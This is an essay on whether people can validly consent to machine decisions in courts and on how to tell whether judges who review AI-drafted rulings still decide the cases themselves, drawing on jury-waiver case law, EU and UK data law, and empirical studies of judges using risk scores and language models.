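Courts can refuse to enforce grossly unfair arbitration terms, and the large arbitration providers cap what consumers pay. But the Supreme Court has been unwilling to treat a high price as the loss of a right. In *American Express v. Italian Colors Restaurant* (2013), merchants showed that proving their claim would require an expert study costing at least several hundred thousand dollars, while no single merchant could recover more than about $38,500. Their contract barred them from arbitrating together and sharing the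 cost. The Court enforced it, reasoning that a merchant could still bring the claim alone, even if doing so made no financial sense.

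## Does a right that can be waived protect human decision?

Sir Geoffrey Vos believes people have a right to a human judge, and would let a machine decide a case only if the parties had given free and fully informed consent. American defendants who pleaded guilty also gave up the jury by choice, and a judge had to find each plea voluntary before accepting it.

In a speech at Durham University, *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos (2025) asked what would happen once human judges became too slow and expensive compared with machines. He also withdrew his earlier claim that people would never accept a machine's decision on an emotional matter, and now thinks some parents may prefer to have a machine decide custody of their children. If he is right, people will readily consent to machine decisions, and his rule will protect human judging only if those who refuse can still get a judge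 on tolerable terms.

### How Americans became free to give up the jury

Some leading American courts once held that a person accused of a serious crime could not give up the jury. In 1858 New York's highest court heard the appeal of a man named Cancemi, whom eleven jurors had convicted of murder after he asked to continue without the twelfth. The court threw out the verdict, reasoning that the public has its own interest in the life and liberty of citizens, so neither the prisoner nor the prosecutor could agree to change the tribunal. It also found no good reason why a defendant who could give up one juror could not give up all twelve.

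Other judges followed. In *Thompson v. Utah* (1898), the Supreme Court remarked that a man accused of a felony could not validly consent to a jury of eight. Judge Lurton, who later joined that court, held that a defendant may waive a great deal, but not "that which concerns both himself and the public."

The U.S. Supreme Court changed the federal rule in *Patton v. United States* (1930). The defendants were accused of conspiring to bribe a Prohibition agent. A week into the trial a juror fell seriously ill, and both sides agreed to finish with eleven. After the jury found them guilty, the defendants appealed, arguing that they had lacked the power to agree.

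The Court would not treat eleven jurors as close enough to twelve. It said that giving up one juror was legally the same as giving up the whole jury. It therefore had to decide whether the Constitution had made the jury part of the structure of government, which no defendant could consent away, or had only given the accused a right, which he could decline. The Court found nothing in the debates of the founding period to support the structural reading and held that the jury was a right.

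Its strongest argument was based on guilty pleas. Everyone accepted that a defendant could plead guilty and have no trial at all, so it made little sense to forbid him the smaller step of letting a judge try him. This argument is hard to answer, but it turned an exception nobody questioned into the reason for abandoning the rule. A similar argument could be made for machines. Once the law lets people accept a machine's ruling on a small debt, someone will ask why they can't accept one on a large debt.

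However, the Court required the defendant's express and intelligent consent, the prosecutor's agreement, and the trial judge's approval. Judges were to take more care with graver charges and not approve waivers "as a mere matter of rote." The Court called jury trial the normal and usually preferable way to settle the facts of a serious case.

It also quoted at length from Judge Aldrich's dissent in an earlier case. Aldrich dismissed the fear that accused people would waive away their liberty and go to jail: "There is not now, and never was, any practical danger of that." A figure in the government's own argument may cast doubt on his assurance. In 1924, more than 90 percent of the cases tried in Baltimore's criminal court went ahead without a jury. The government cited the practice to show that waiver had a long and respectable history in Maryland, but it also shows how rare juries can become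 once waiver is routine.

Forty years later the question was how much pressure a defendant could face before a choice stopped being voluntary. The federal kidnapping law allowed a death sentence only if a jury recommended it, so a defendant who pleaded guilty could not be executed. In 1968 the Supreme Court struck down the law's death penalty because it discouraged people from using their right to a jury. Brady, a prisoner who had pleaded guilty under the same law, had been asking the courts to undo his plea since 1967, and he relied on that ruling.

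In *Brady v. United States* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Brady, holding that a guilty plea is not invalid merely because the defendant entered it to avoid a possible death sentence. Brady had a competent lawyer, the trial judge had twice asked him whether the plea was voluntary, and the lower courts had found that he pleaded guilty because a co-defendant had decided to testify. *Plea Bargaining Leading Constitutional Cases* summarizes the test as whether the defendant knew the direct consequences of the plea and had faced no threats, misrepresentation or improper promises. That same year, the Court also upheld a guilty plea from a man named Alford, who still insisted he was innocent.

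When Paul Hayes's prosecutor threatened him with a life sentence, courts already looked mainly at whether a defendant understood his options, and much less at whether the options were fair. A litigant who can have a machine's ruling tomorrow or a judge's in three years understands his options. Vos's rule will protect him only if "free" means more than American courts have required of a guilty plea.

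### A jury the accused cannot refuse

Australia has a stricter rule, under which a defendant tried on indictment for a federal offence cannot waive a jury. Section 80 of its constitution provides that such a trial "shall be by jury". Article III of the American constitution uses almost the same words, but American courts allow waiver. In *Brown v The Queen* (1986), a man facing a federal drugs charge in South Australia asked for a trial by judge alone, which state law allowed. The Australian High Court refused by three votes to two, because the majority thought section 80 served the community as well as the accused. A larger majority kept the rule in *Alqudsi v The Queen* (2016).

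The rule prevents one thing that happened in Baltimore, defendants exchanging a jury trial for a trial before a judge. It does not prevent guilty pleas, because a defendant who pleads guilty has no trial. It also applies only to trials on indictment, the formal procedure for serious crime, and Parliament decides which offences must be tried that way. For many offences that carry up to ten years in prison, the federal Crimes Act still lets a defendant give up the jury and have a magistrate hear the case, if the prosecutor also consents. In return, the maximum sentence drops to two years.

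A ban on trial by machine could give the same partial protection, because it would guarantee a human at every trial without ensuring that many cases went to trial.

### What European law lets people sign away

The best-known right to a human decision is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are three exceptions:

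- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the result. Under the other exception, the legislature chooses the safeguards.

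The GDPR sets a stricter standard for consent than *Brady* did. Under its preamble, consent is not free if people cannot refuse without detriment, and it is unlikely to be free when they give it to a public authority much more powerful than they are. A court that offered a decision by machine tomorrow or by a judge in three years would struggle to meet that standard, but it would not need consent if a statute authorised the machine. Consent is the most demanding of the three exceptions, so an organisation that can use another has little reason to rely on it. A separate EU directive covers police and prosecutors. It has no consent exception and leaves the matter to legislation.

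The word "solely" might let an organisation avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. But according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA could deny making any decision and the bank could say it did not know how the score worked.

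The same reasoning could apply to a judge who nearly always adopts a program's recommendation. The judgment concerned credit, though, and a court that extended it to judges would have to say how often a judge must disagree with a program before the decision counts as the judge's own.

Article 22 may also become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite it as a list of permitted automated decisions, and to let an organisation call such a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Vos still quoted the original wording in August 2026, so the proposal had apparently not become law by then.

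The United Kingdom has already gone further. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with rules that took effect in February 2026. Organisations no longer need a contract, a statute or consent for most significant automated decisions. They must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. The old limits survive mainly for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so an employee who merely clicks to approve it does not count. For most decisions, people in Britain have therefore lost the right to refuse automation beforehand and can only challenge the result, which leaves anyone who doesn't complain with the automated decision.

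Litigants cannot waive the duties in the EU's AI Act, because the Act places them on suppliers and users. It classes tools that help judges research or apply the law as high-risk, along with similar tools in private dispute resolution. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these tools so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and override their output. These duties are not yet in force for courts, and an amending law moved the date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. As Vos pointed out, they also do not stop a machine from recommending an outcome. The preamble says that the final decision must remain a human activity, but a preamble is not binding by itself.

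Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing before an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". Vos thinks an AI probably cannot be such a tribunal, because its responses come from its training, it cannot feel mercy, and a judge's ruling is final, whereas people can challenge an official's decision in court. He concedes that upbringing and education shape humans too, and says he can see both sides. He also notes that if a machine cannot be an independent tribunal, every ruling that relies partly on machine learning might breach Article 6, and governments might then want to soften it.

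Even if Vos is right about Article 6, people can waive much of it, and his consent rule assumes that they can waive the human judge. As in *Patton*, the question is whether a human tribunal is only the parties' right, which they can waive, or part of the structure of justice, which they cannot.

The European Court of Human Rights at least considers the pressure behind a waiver. In *Deweer v Belgium* (1980), a prosecutor accused a butcher of overcharging for pork and told him that his shop would stay closed until the case ended unless he paid 10,000 francs to settle. He paid, and the court found that constraint had tainted his waiver because closure was so much worse than paying. In 2018 it held that the speed skater Claudia Pechstein had not freely accepted sports arbitration, since her only alternative was to give up her profession. These rulings would help a litigant whom a court had pressed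 to accept a machine's decision. But the court is not hostile to bargains, and in 2014 it upheld a Georgian plea bargain made when the country's courts acquitted almost nobody.

### American law when nobody asked for consent

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 22. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubted that it needs one. He examined four grounds for such a right: human decisions might be more accurate across the population; people might have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons; machine decisions might be poorly reasoned or not tailored enough to the individual; and machine decisions might harm third parties. He found that none of these supports a general right to a human decision. He proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court.

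In his view, the state should have to show that its machine works well for everyone, whether or not anyone agreed to use it. This requirement suits bail decisions, because officials can compare a program's predictions with how many people fail to appear. It is harder to apply to disputes over child custody or the meaning of a contract, where no later event reveals the right answer.

The structure of the federal courts may offer more protection. The Constitution gives federal judicial power to judges with life tenure, but the parties to a civil case can consent to a magistrate judge, who serves a fixed term. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Schor* (1986), the Supreme Court said that a litigant can waive his personal right to a life-tenured judge, but that consent is not decisive where the independence of the courts is at stake, because the parties cannot be expected to protect it.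 This position falls between the two answers in *Patton*. A court that applied *Schor* to AI might allow machine rulings by consent while they were few and life-tenured judges supervised them, but object if they began to replace the judges.

Private arbitration lies largely outside those protections. Horton (2024), in *Forced Robot Arbitration*, cites an estimate that 60 million non-union workers in the United States were subject to compulsory arbitration clauses. He expects companies to automate some of that arbitration, because it is already private and often produces no written reasons, so unexplained decisions by a machine would differ little from current practice. But he argues that in 1925, when Congress passed the Federal Arbitration Act, "arbitration" meant a decision by a person. If courts agreed, federal law would not require them to enforce a clause that sends workers to a machine,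 and each state could decide whether to allow such clauses. Gandall and colleagues interpret the Act the opposite way.

This assumes that someone asks the litigant first, but a judge could hand a decision to AI without telling anyone. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer, sued Mari Parlade, the judge in his Nevada family court case, for allegedly relying wholly on AI to rule in it. Judges are immune from lawsuits over their judicial acts, but Phillips argued that a judge who delegates the entire decision has not performed a judicial act.

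On 12 August 2026 a federal court dismissed his suit against the judge. The court reasoned that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and that this ruling concerned a case before her, so it was a judicial act however she had reached it (quoted in Berman 2026, *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI*). Berman adds that no fact in the decision supports the claim that she used AI. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* notes that the court did not decide whether such use would be lawful.

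The result is unsurprising, since immunity covers even malicious rulings, and without it many losing parties would sue the judge. The usual remedy for a bad ruling is an appeal. But an appeal court mostly sees the ruling and the record, and neither has to show whether the judge or an AI did the reasoning. People cannot refuse the use of AI if they never learn of it, and even the appeal judges may not know. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) describes an appeal in a Texas election case whose trial judge had told a newspaper that he used AI on some aspects of a case of that kind. The appeal court repeated a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" but was not certain that the judge had been talking about the case before it.

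### A conviction without a magistrate

In April 2022 the British Parliament approved a procedure for England and Wales in which no human decides anything about the individual case. The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 calls it automatic online conviction, and it would work like this:

1. A prosecutor, such as a train company, charges someone with a minor offence and offers the online option.
2. The accused reads the details on a website, pleads guilty and agrees to an automatic conviction.
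3. The system records the conviction and issues a penalty that regulations have fixed in advance. It consists of a standard fine and can include costs, a surcharge and compensation.

Anyone who declines goes through the ordinary process, in which a magistrate decides.

The procedure is open only to adults accused of an offence that cannot lead to prison and that ministers have listed in regulations. The government said it would begin with travelling without a train or tram ticket and fishing without a licence. A magistrates' court can set aside a conviction that appears unjust. There is no sign that ministers have listed any offences yet, so the procedure does not appear to be in use.

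This doesn't need AI, since a simple program can apply a fixed fine, but a machine still makes the decision. The case for allowing it is about as strong as a case for machine decisions can be, because the accused admits the offence, knows the penalty before agreeing and can choose a magistrate instead. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in 1984 that officials may punish minor offences without a court, as long as the person can take the matter to a proper tribunal afterwards.

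Even at this scale, people may still plead guilty when they have a defence that would probably succeed. Suppose the online penalty is 180 pounds, and a passenger thinks she has a defence because the ticket machine at her station was broken. Contesting the charge would cost her a day's pay of 100 pounds, and she sees a 30 percent chance of losing and paying 500. Her expected cost is 100 + 0.3 × 500, or 250 pounds, so pleading guilty is cheaper even though she thinks she would probably win. A magistrate who read her explanation might refuse the plea, but she could not give one on a website that offered only a box to tick.

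A fixed fine is also the same for rich and poor, whereas English courts adjust fines to income. If the standard fine was 100 pounds and a magistrate would have fined someone on benefits 40, that person would pay 60 pounds extra for convenience, perhaps without knowing it.

The human the website would replace has not always been much of a safeguard. In England a single magistrate already decides many minor cases on paper. For years, train companies used this procedure to prosecute a fare offence it did not cover, and magistrates convicted people. In August 2024 the chief magistrate declared a group of these convictions void for that reason, and his ruling was expected to affect more than 74,000 cases. A program that checked each charge against a list of permitted offences would have rejected all of these charges.

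### Designs that might keep consent real

American federal courts already have a way to keep judges from pressing parties to consent to a magistrate judge. The court tells the parties that they can refuse without harming their case, and no judge learns how a party answered unless everyone has agreed. A court could offer machine rulings on the same terms. Litigants could then refuse without fear of irritating a judge, but they might still consent to avoid a long wait for a human ruling.

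To deal with the queue, a court could charge the same fee on both tracks and promise the same speed. But speed and low cost are the main reasons to use a machine. The court could equalise the tracks by delaying the machine's rulings, which would help nobody, or by hiring enough judges to keep up, which costs the money it hoped to save. Limiting the difference in waiting times might be more realistic. The builder who would lose 4,400 dollars by waiting two years for a judge would lose only about 950 if no one waited more than six months. Some builders would accept that loss to have a human judge, but the court could keep to the limit only if its budget allowed it each year.

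Courts could also make the human judge the default, so that a case went to a machine only if both parties asked. Defaults can have a large effect when people have no strong reason to choose. In an American study of company pensions, Madrian and Shea (2001) found that participation among new employees rose from 49 to 86 percent when enrolment became automatic. But a jury trial has always been the default for serious federal crimes, and more than nine in ten defendants actively give it up. A default seems to have little effect when keeping it can mean years more in prison, and it may also have little effect when giving it up saves enough time and money.

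The timing of consent also matters. Under EU law, a consumer who agrees to out-of-court dispute resolution before a dispute arises is not bound by that agreement if it would deprive her of the right to go to court. A similar rule for machine rulings would keep companies from obtaining consent through their standard terms. Companies would object that almost nobody would then use the machine, and the AI Arbitrator's slow start gives that objection some support.

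The strictest design is to allow no waiver in some cases, perhaps those involving prison, custody of children or removal from the country. A judge would then have to decide them, even if a machine could do so faster. The justices in *Patton* gave the classic objection to such a ban, which is that it would "convert a privilege into an imperative requirement." Two parents who both trusted the machine, and wanted an answer before the school year began, would have to wait for a judge neither had asked for. Legislatures could also take offences and disputes off the protected list, as Australia's Parliament can when it decides which crimes need an indictment.

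A milder version would let the machine decide only in favour of the person with most to lose. It could release a defendant on bail, for instance, but only a judge could keep him in jail. Fewer people would then lose their freedom while waiting for a human, but victims and prosecutors would have to accept releases that no human had considered.

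## Does a judge who reviews machine output still decide?

Consent rules don't protect someone whose judge glances at a machine's draft and signs it. Vos expects this from a judge with 1,000 recommendations to approve. Most research on judges and algorithms finds instead that judges often ignore the machine's recommendations. But that research covers simple risk scores, and ignoring a score is much easier than rewriting a finished draft.

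### What judges use AI for now

The best count of American judges' AI use comes from a survey led by Northwestern University researchers. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed questions in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges they had listed. Of the 112 who answered, 61.6 percent had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 22.4 percent used one weekly or daily.

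The judges mostly used AI for work other than deciding cases. Thirty percent used it for legal research and 15.5 percent for reviewing documents. Of the 110 who answered the question about tasks, two used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. Five said it informed their decisions, and two said they used it to make decisions.

The sample was random, but the judges who replied may not be typical. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, and judges who rely on it heavily may have been less willing to say so. The share of AI users in the sample would be 14 percent if none of the 390 judges who did not reply used AI, and 91 percent if all of them did. Only six appeals judges replied. Fifteen judges reported using a particular AI tool but said a few questions later that they did not use AI in their work.

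Judges know even less about what their staff do. Several told the researchers they were not sure whether their clerks used AI. One described a clerk who tried it out of curiosity on a question she had already researched, and 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake.

Sometimes such errors get past the judge. Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* describes two federal judges who issued documents last year with nonexistent cases and false quotations, which they blamed on a clerk and an intern who had used AI. Lawyers in the cases noticed the errors. Saxena's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (2026) reports that a California appeals court reprimanded a trial judge in March for signing an order without checking the citations the parties had supplied. These failures came to light because anyone can look up a citation, but that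 kind of check would not reveal that a draft had a witness wrong.

State courts are going further with drafting. Learned Hand, a start-up, sells a tool that researches points of law, summarises motions and drafts rulings. The company told Wu that trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court use it. According to Learned Hand (2025), staff in Michigan compared the tool's output with the court's own work on past cases before the court signed a contract.

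CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) describes the pilot in Los Angeles, where the court has a contract worth about $314,000. Six judges and their research attorneys use the tool, mainly in civil cases. The contract also covers criminal motions to keep evidence out of a trial and motions from convicted people to reopen their cases. The court said it tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided, though the contract allows tests on live cases. It also said full use is months or years away. Learned Hand says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had published no results by May.

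Litigants may not find out that AI drafted a document, because the court's policy requires disclosure only when generative AI wrote all of it. A judge who changed a few sentences of an AI draft would apparently not have to disclose its use.

The judges Wu interviewed said they decide first and then let AI draft the ruling. That order matters because a judge who reads a draft before deciding can end up using it as a starting point. One Los Angeles judge, who spoke to CalMatters anonymously, feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis." Psychologists call this anchoring. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, lists several experiments in which professional judges were prone to it.

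Deciding before AI writes a draft doesn't entirely remove the problem. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who co-wrote the survey, told Wu that he often begins preparing for a hearing by having AI build a timeline of the case. He may also ask it for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. By the time he decides, a program has influenced which facts he noticed. He says he also does his own preparation, which guards against this influence, but a busier judge might skip it.

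### Drafts and warnings in China

China's courts have used such tools more widely than America's. In some Chinese courts, software finds similar past cases and drafts judgments. Some systems also compare a judge's proposed sentence with those in similar cases and issue a warning if it is unusual. China's Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI output may serve only as a reference and that judges must make the decisions.

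Even a published override rate would be hard to interpret in a court like this. Suppose a judge has read the whole file and wants to impose three years, but the program suggests four, and she would have to explain any departure to a superior who monitors them. She may well impose four. The record would then show agreement, just as it would for a judge who accepted the suggestion without reading anything. She would have genuinely reviewed the case but hardly made the decision herself. Satterthwaite's report for the United Nations describes this kind of pressure to conform, which careful reading would not relieve.

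### Judges who ignored the score

Researchers have studied risk scores in real courtrooms longer than any other kind of machine output. A typical score adds up points for facts such as age and past convictions to estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Most scores in use rely on older statistical methods and have little in common with a language model.

In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that judges changed how they set bail, but only slightly more defendants were released, and judges gradually returned to their old habits within a few years.

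Virginia introduced a score in 2003 to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could keep out of prison. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found in a 2024 study that judges often departed from its advice. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, an offender's age, marital status and job all made judges more likely to give a lighter sentence than the score advised, while black offenders tended to get longer sentences than it implied. The score's influence also shrank over time, contrary to a theory of growing dependence.

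The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial of 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. Chance determined whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used bail score, and its recommendation. Judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70 percent of the time. They made mistakes, measured by whether defendants reoffended, as often as in cases where judges had not seen it. A later analysis suggested that the judges had reason to be wary, because following the recommendations alone would have meant cash bail for more people who did not need it.

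A judge who had never seen the recommendation would also have agreed with it much of the time, so the 70 percent figure does not show how often the recommendation changed a decision. To measure that, researchers have to compare how often judges agree with the recommendation when they see it and when they don't.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing, and they find no evidence that judges rely too much on the scores. They think this should calm fears of automation bias, but they note that the good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all of them American.

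That reassurance seems fair for risk scores, but it is a poor guide to draft judgments. A judge at a bail hearing has to decide whether to release the defendant with or without a score, and ignoring the score takes no extra time, so even a busy judge has little reason to defer to it. Rejecting a 12-page draft means writing much of it again, which gives a judge with 40 cases waiting a strong reason to accept it.

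### Reviewers with a language model

Experiments with language models are newer. The most relevant, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), began by checking how well humans reviewed cases on their own. It audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment. Four percent had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. Another 10 percent called for a smaller award, and 32 percent had errors that the creditor should have corrected first.

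Court staff spend an average of four minutes on each of these cases, or a little over four seconds a page for a file of about 55 pages. In a random sample of 92 requests for judgment, the court rejected none on any of the grounds the researchers checked, although six had defects that should have led to rejection. The court approved these requests with little scrutiny even though no AI was involved.

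The researchers then built an assistant that checks each legal requirement, recommends an answer and quotes the passage in the file that supports it. They recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. The students had the assistant's help for half of the reviews. With its help, they got 6 percent more of the requirements right and took 26 percent less time on each one.

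Students working with the assistant also beat the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though by small margins, so they were not just copying its answers. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some where students working without it had answered correctly. Even so, they gained more from its correct answers than they lost by accepting wrong ones.

This is the best evidence so far that a person can review a machine's legal work and still contribute something. The design probably helped a lot, because checking a quoted date against a page is quicker than finding the date among 55 pages, and the assistant did best on requirements that involved that sort of search. In an earlier experiment that Worledge and colleagues cite, 206 law students read legal complaints. Having AI highlight the important passages cut their time by 30 percent without a measured loss of quality, while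 AI summaries alone saved no time and did not improve the work.

The students worked through an explicit checklist, had more than twice as long per case as court staff do, and reviewed 12 cases in one sitting rather than thousands over a year. There were also few serious defects. Students without the assistant rejected eight of the 11 cases with a fatal defect, and students with it rejected nine. Before buying such a tool, a court would need to know whether the benefit would last through four-minute reviews and a year of routine work.

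In a much larger experiment, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 working trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The largest group got JudgeGPT, a chatbot that can search Pakistani statutes and past rulings, along with six lectures on how to use it. A second group got the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, and a third got only the general course. In districts with a typical share of judges from the largest group, courts resolved 6.3 percent more cases. Appeals fell slightly, and the quality of the written opinions did not decline as far as the researchers could measure.

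Before the trial, these judges decided an average of 115 cases a month and spent about 16 hours a week on legal research and writing judgments. That is roughly 37 minutes of research and writing per case, so a tool that saves even ten minutes matters a good deal. The judges used the chatbot mainly to clarify points of law and to help with drafting. Their training encouraged them to use it to improve text they had written and discouraged open-ended legal questions, where its answers are hardest to check.

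The trial measured the courts' output and gives only indirect evidence of who decided the cases. The fall in appeals is encouraging, but a losing party can't appeal over a misreading that nobody noticed. The researchers also used a language model to judge the quality of the opinions. Its judgments matched those of two Pakistani lawyers about 71 percent of the time, and the lawyers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. The model was therefore about as reliable as a lawyer, though lawyers often disagree on this question.

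Review is hard partly because a bad draft can look like a good one. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had language models sit the written exam for Poland's appeal chamber for public contracts. None passed, and the best scored 37 out of 100. Newer models would probably do better, but one comment from the examiners, "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully," still applies to any fluent program.

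### Fraud findings in Michigan

Benefits agencies have already penalized people on the basis of machine output that nobody had read carefully. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' reports and sent the claimant a questionnaire when the two did not match. If the claimant failed to answer within about ten days, or gave an answer the system did not accept, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud with no human involved. The claimant then had to repay the money plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the state could collect it from wages and tax refunds.

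Automatic findings stopped in 2015. When the agency later re-examined about 22,000 of them, it found that 93 percent were wrong. Its completed review covered about 40,000 automatic findings and found that about 85 percent were wrong. The review also covered more than 22,000 findings in which an employee had played some part, and about 44 percent of those were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but a process that is wrong nearly half the time offers little protection, even with a human involved.

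Every claimant had the right to appeal. But the agency sent many notices to old addresses or to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended, and the 30-day deadline passed before they knew about the accusation. Appeals helped claimants who learned of the finding in time, but most of the rest had to wait for lawsuits and the agency's own review. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court confirmed that claimants could sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

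MiDAS was a crude system that treated mismatched wage records as dishonesty, and a modern language model might well have identified the innocent explanations. The case is more relevant to review than to accuracy, because the agency issued tens of thousands of false accusations over almost two years with a full set of formal safeguards in place.

Nevada's unemployment agency planned a system that more closely resembled a judge reviewing a machine's draft. In 2024 it arranged for a Google model to read the transcripts of appeal hearings and draft the rulings, with a human referee reviewing each one. Before the system was in use, officials predicted that it could cut the time needed to write a ruling from several hours to as little as five minutes in some cases.

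Five minutes might be enough for a referee who heard the case that morning and remembers the witnesses. A referee who heard it three weeks and 40 hearings ago could not reread the transcript in that time and would have to trust the draft's account of what people said. Researchers could learn which case is more common by measuring how often referees change the drafts, and whether they change fewer when more time has passed since the hearing.

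### The price of catching a mistake

Suppose a court receives 1,000 machine drafts and a judge spends 30 minutes reviewing each, or 500 hours in all. If 3 percent of the drafts are wrong and the judge catches half of the errors, the judge corrects 15 drafts, or one for every 33 hours of review. If the machine improves until only 0.3 percent are wrong, the same 500 hours correct one or two drafts, or about one for every 333 hours. If a judge's time costs $200 an hour, the cost of catching one error rises from about $6,700 to about $67,000.

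A legislature might pay for careful review to spare someone a wrongful prison sentence, but it is unlikely to do so over a disputed invoice for 900 dollars. As the machine improves, review catches fewer mistakes and becomes harder to justify, even though each remaining mistake does just as much harm to the person it affects.

The court could bring the time back to 33 hours by cutting each review to three minutes, as long as judges still caught half of the errors. They probably would not at that speed, and they might also stop looking. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. The ratings are self-reported, and careful students may simply find more fabrications,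 but the pattern fits the worry that judges will check less carefully as machines improve.

Review can also introduce mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly changes 1 percent of the drafts that were right. With the weaker machine, the judge spoils about ten drafts but corrects 15, so review reduces the total number of errors. With the better machine, the judge still spoils about ten but corrects only one or two, so litigants would on the whole be better off without the review. The real rate may be higher than 1 percent. In the Los Angeles experiment, students with the assistant wrongly rejected 9 percent of the cases that had no fatal defect, though some of those rejections may have followed a wrong recommendation.

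Reviewing only the drafts most likely to be wrong would take less time. If the better machine could pick out 100 doubtful drafts that contained two of its three errors, a judge could review them in 50 hours and catch one. That is far less than the 333 hours needed per error caught when a judge reviews every draft. But the other 900 rulings would be machine-made decisions, even if a judge signed them, because no human would have judged those cases individually.

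All of this assumes that a draft is either right or wrong. That is true when the draft calculates a deadline or a sum owed, but much less true when it proposes a prison sentence or decides custody of a child, where two good judges can differ. Counting the errors a judge catches also leaves out the value to a litigant of having a person judge the case and answer for the result.

### Telling a deciding judge from an approving one

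The Los Angeles court evaluates its tool every quarter. It told CalMatters that it holds the tool to the standards it sets for law clerks, such as accurate research and sound analysis. Those standards measure the quality of the draft, but a court has to measure what the judge does with the draft to find out whether the judge is deciding.

A court can measure how much a machine influences its judges by having them decide a random sample of cases before they see the machine's answer. This is more informative than the override rate alone, the share of drafts or recommendations that judges reject or change in substance, because a low rate could mean either an inattentive judge or an excellent machine. Suppose judges match the machine 78 percent of the time when they decide first and 96 percent of the time when they see its answer first. The machine's answer is then replacing the judge's own in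 about 18 cases out of 100. Whether that is good or bad depends on who would have been right.

Research on unaided judges gives some idea of how much agreement to expect. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. When two cases were similar, a magistrate reached the same result as in her own earlier case 76 percent of the time, and the same result as a colleague about 55 percent of the time. The cases were similar only in their recorded facts, so some of the differences were surely justified. Still, a magistrate who agreed with a program 96 percent of the time would agree with it far more often than she seems to agree with her own earlier decisions.

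In the same study, simple formulas could predict most of the magistrates' decisions, but 2 to 33 percent of each magistrate's cases fitted no good formula. The researchers read a sample of those files and traced every odd result to an error in the records, charges in another county that the database lacked, or a detail the magistrate had mentioned that was missing from the data. This suggests that if judges are reading the files and deciding for themselves, their overrides of the machine should cluster in cases like these.

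Overrides do not always improve decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 bail judges in which a minority did better than the algorithm when they overruled it, apparently because they gave weight to violent charges and aggravating circumstances. Other judges were too ready to jail people with out-of-state addresses, a poor predictor of whether someone will misbehave. A court that simply set a target for overrides would get more bad overrides as well as more good ones.

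Time per case is easier to collect. Software can record how long a judge spent on a draft and whether she opened the documents behind it. Nobody can read 55 pages in four minutes, so very short times are good evidence that the judge approved the draft without reviewing it. Long times are weaker evidence that she did review it, since she may have left the file open without reading it. Logs of what judges ask a chatbot may be more informative. In Pakistan, the researchers sorted the judges' requests and created a separate category for those in which the judge handed over a substantive part of judging.

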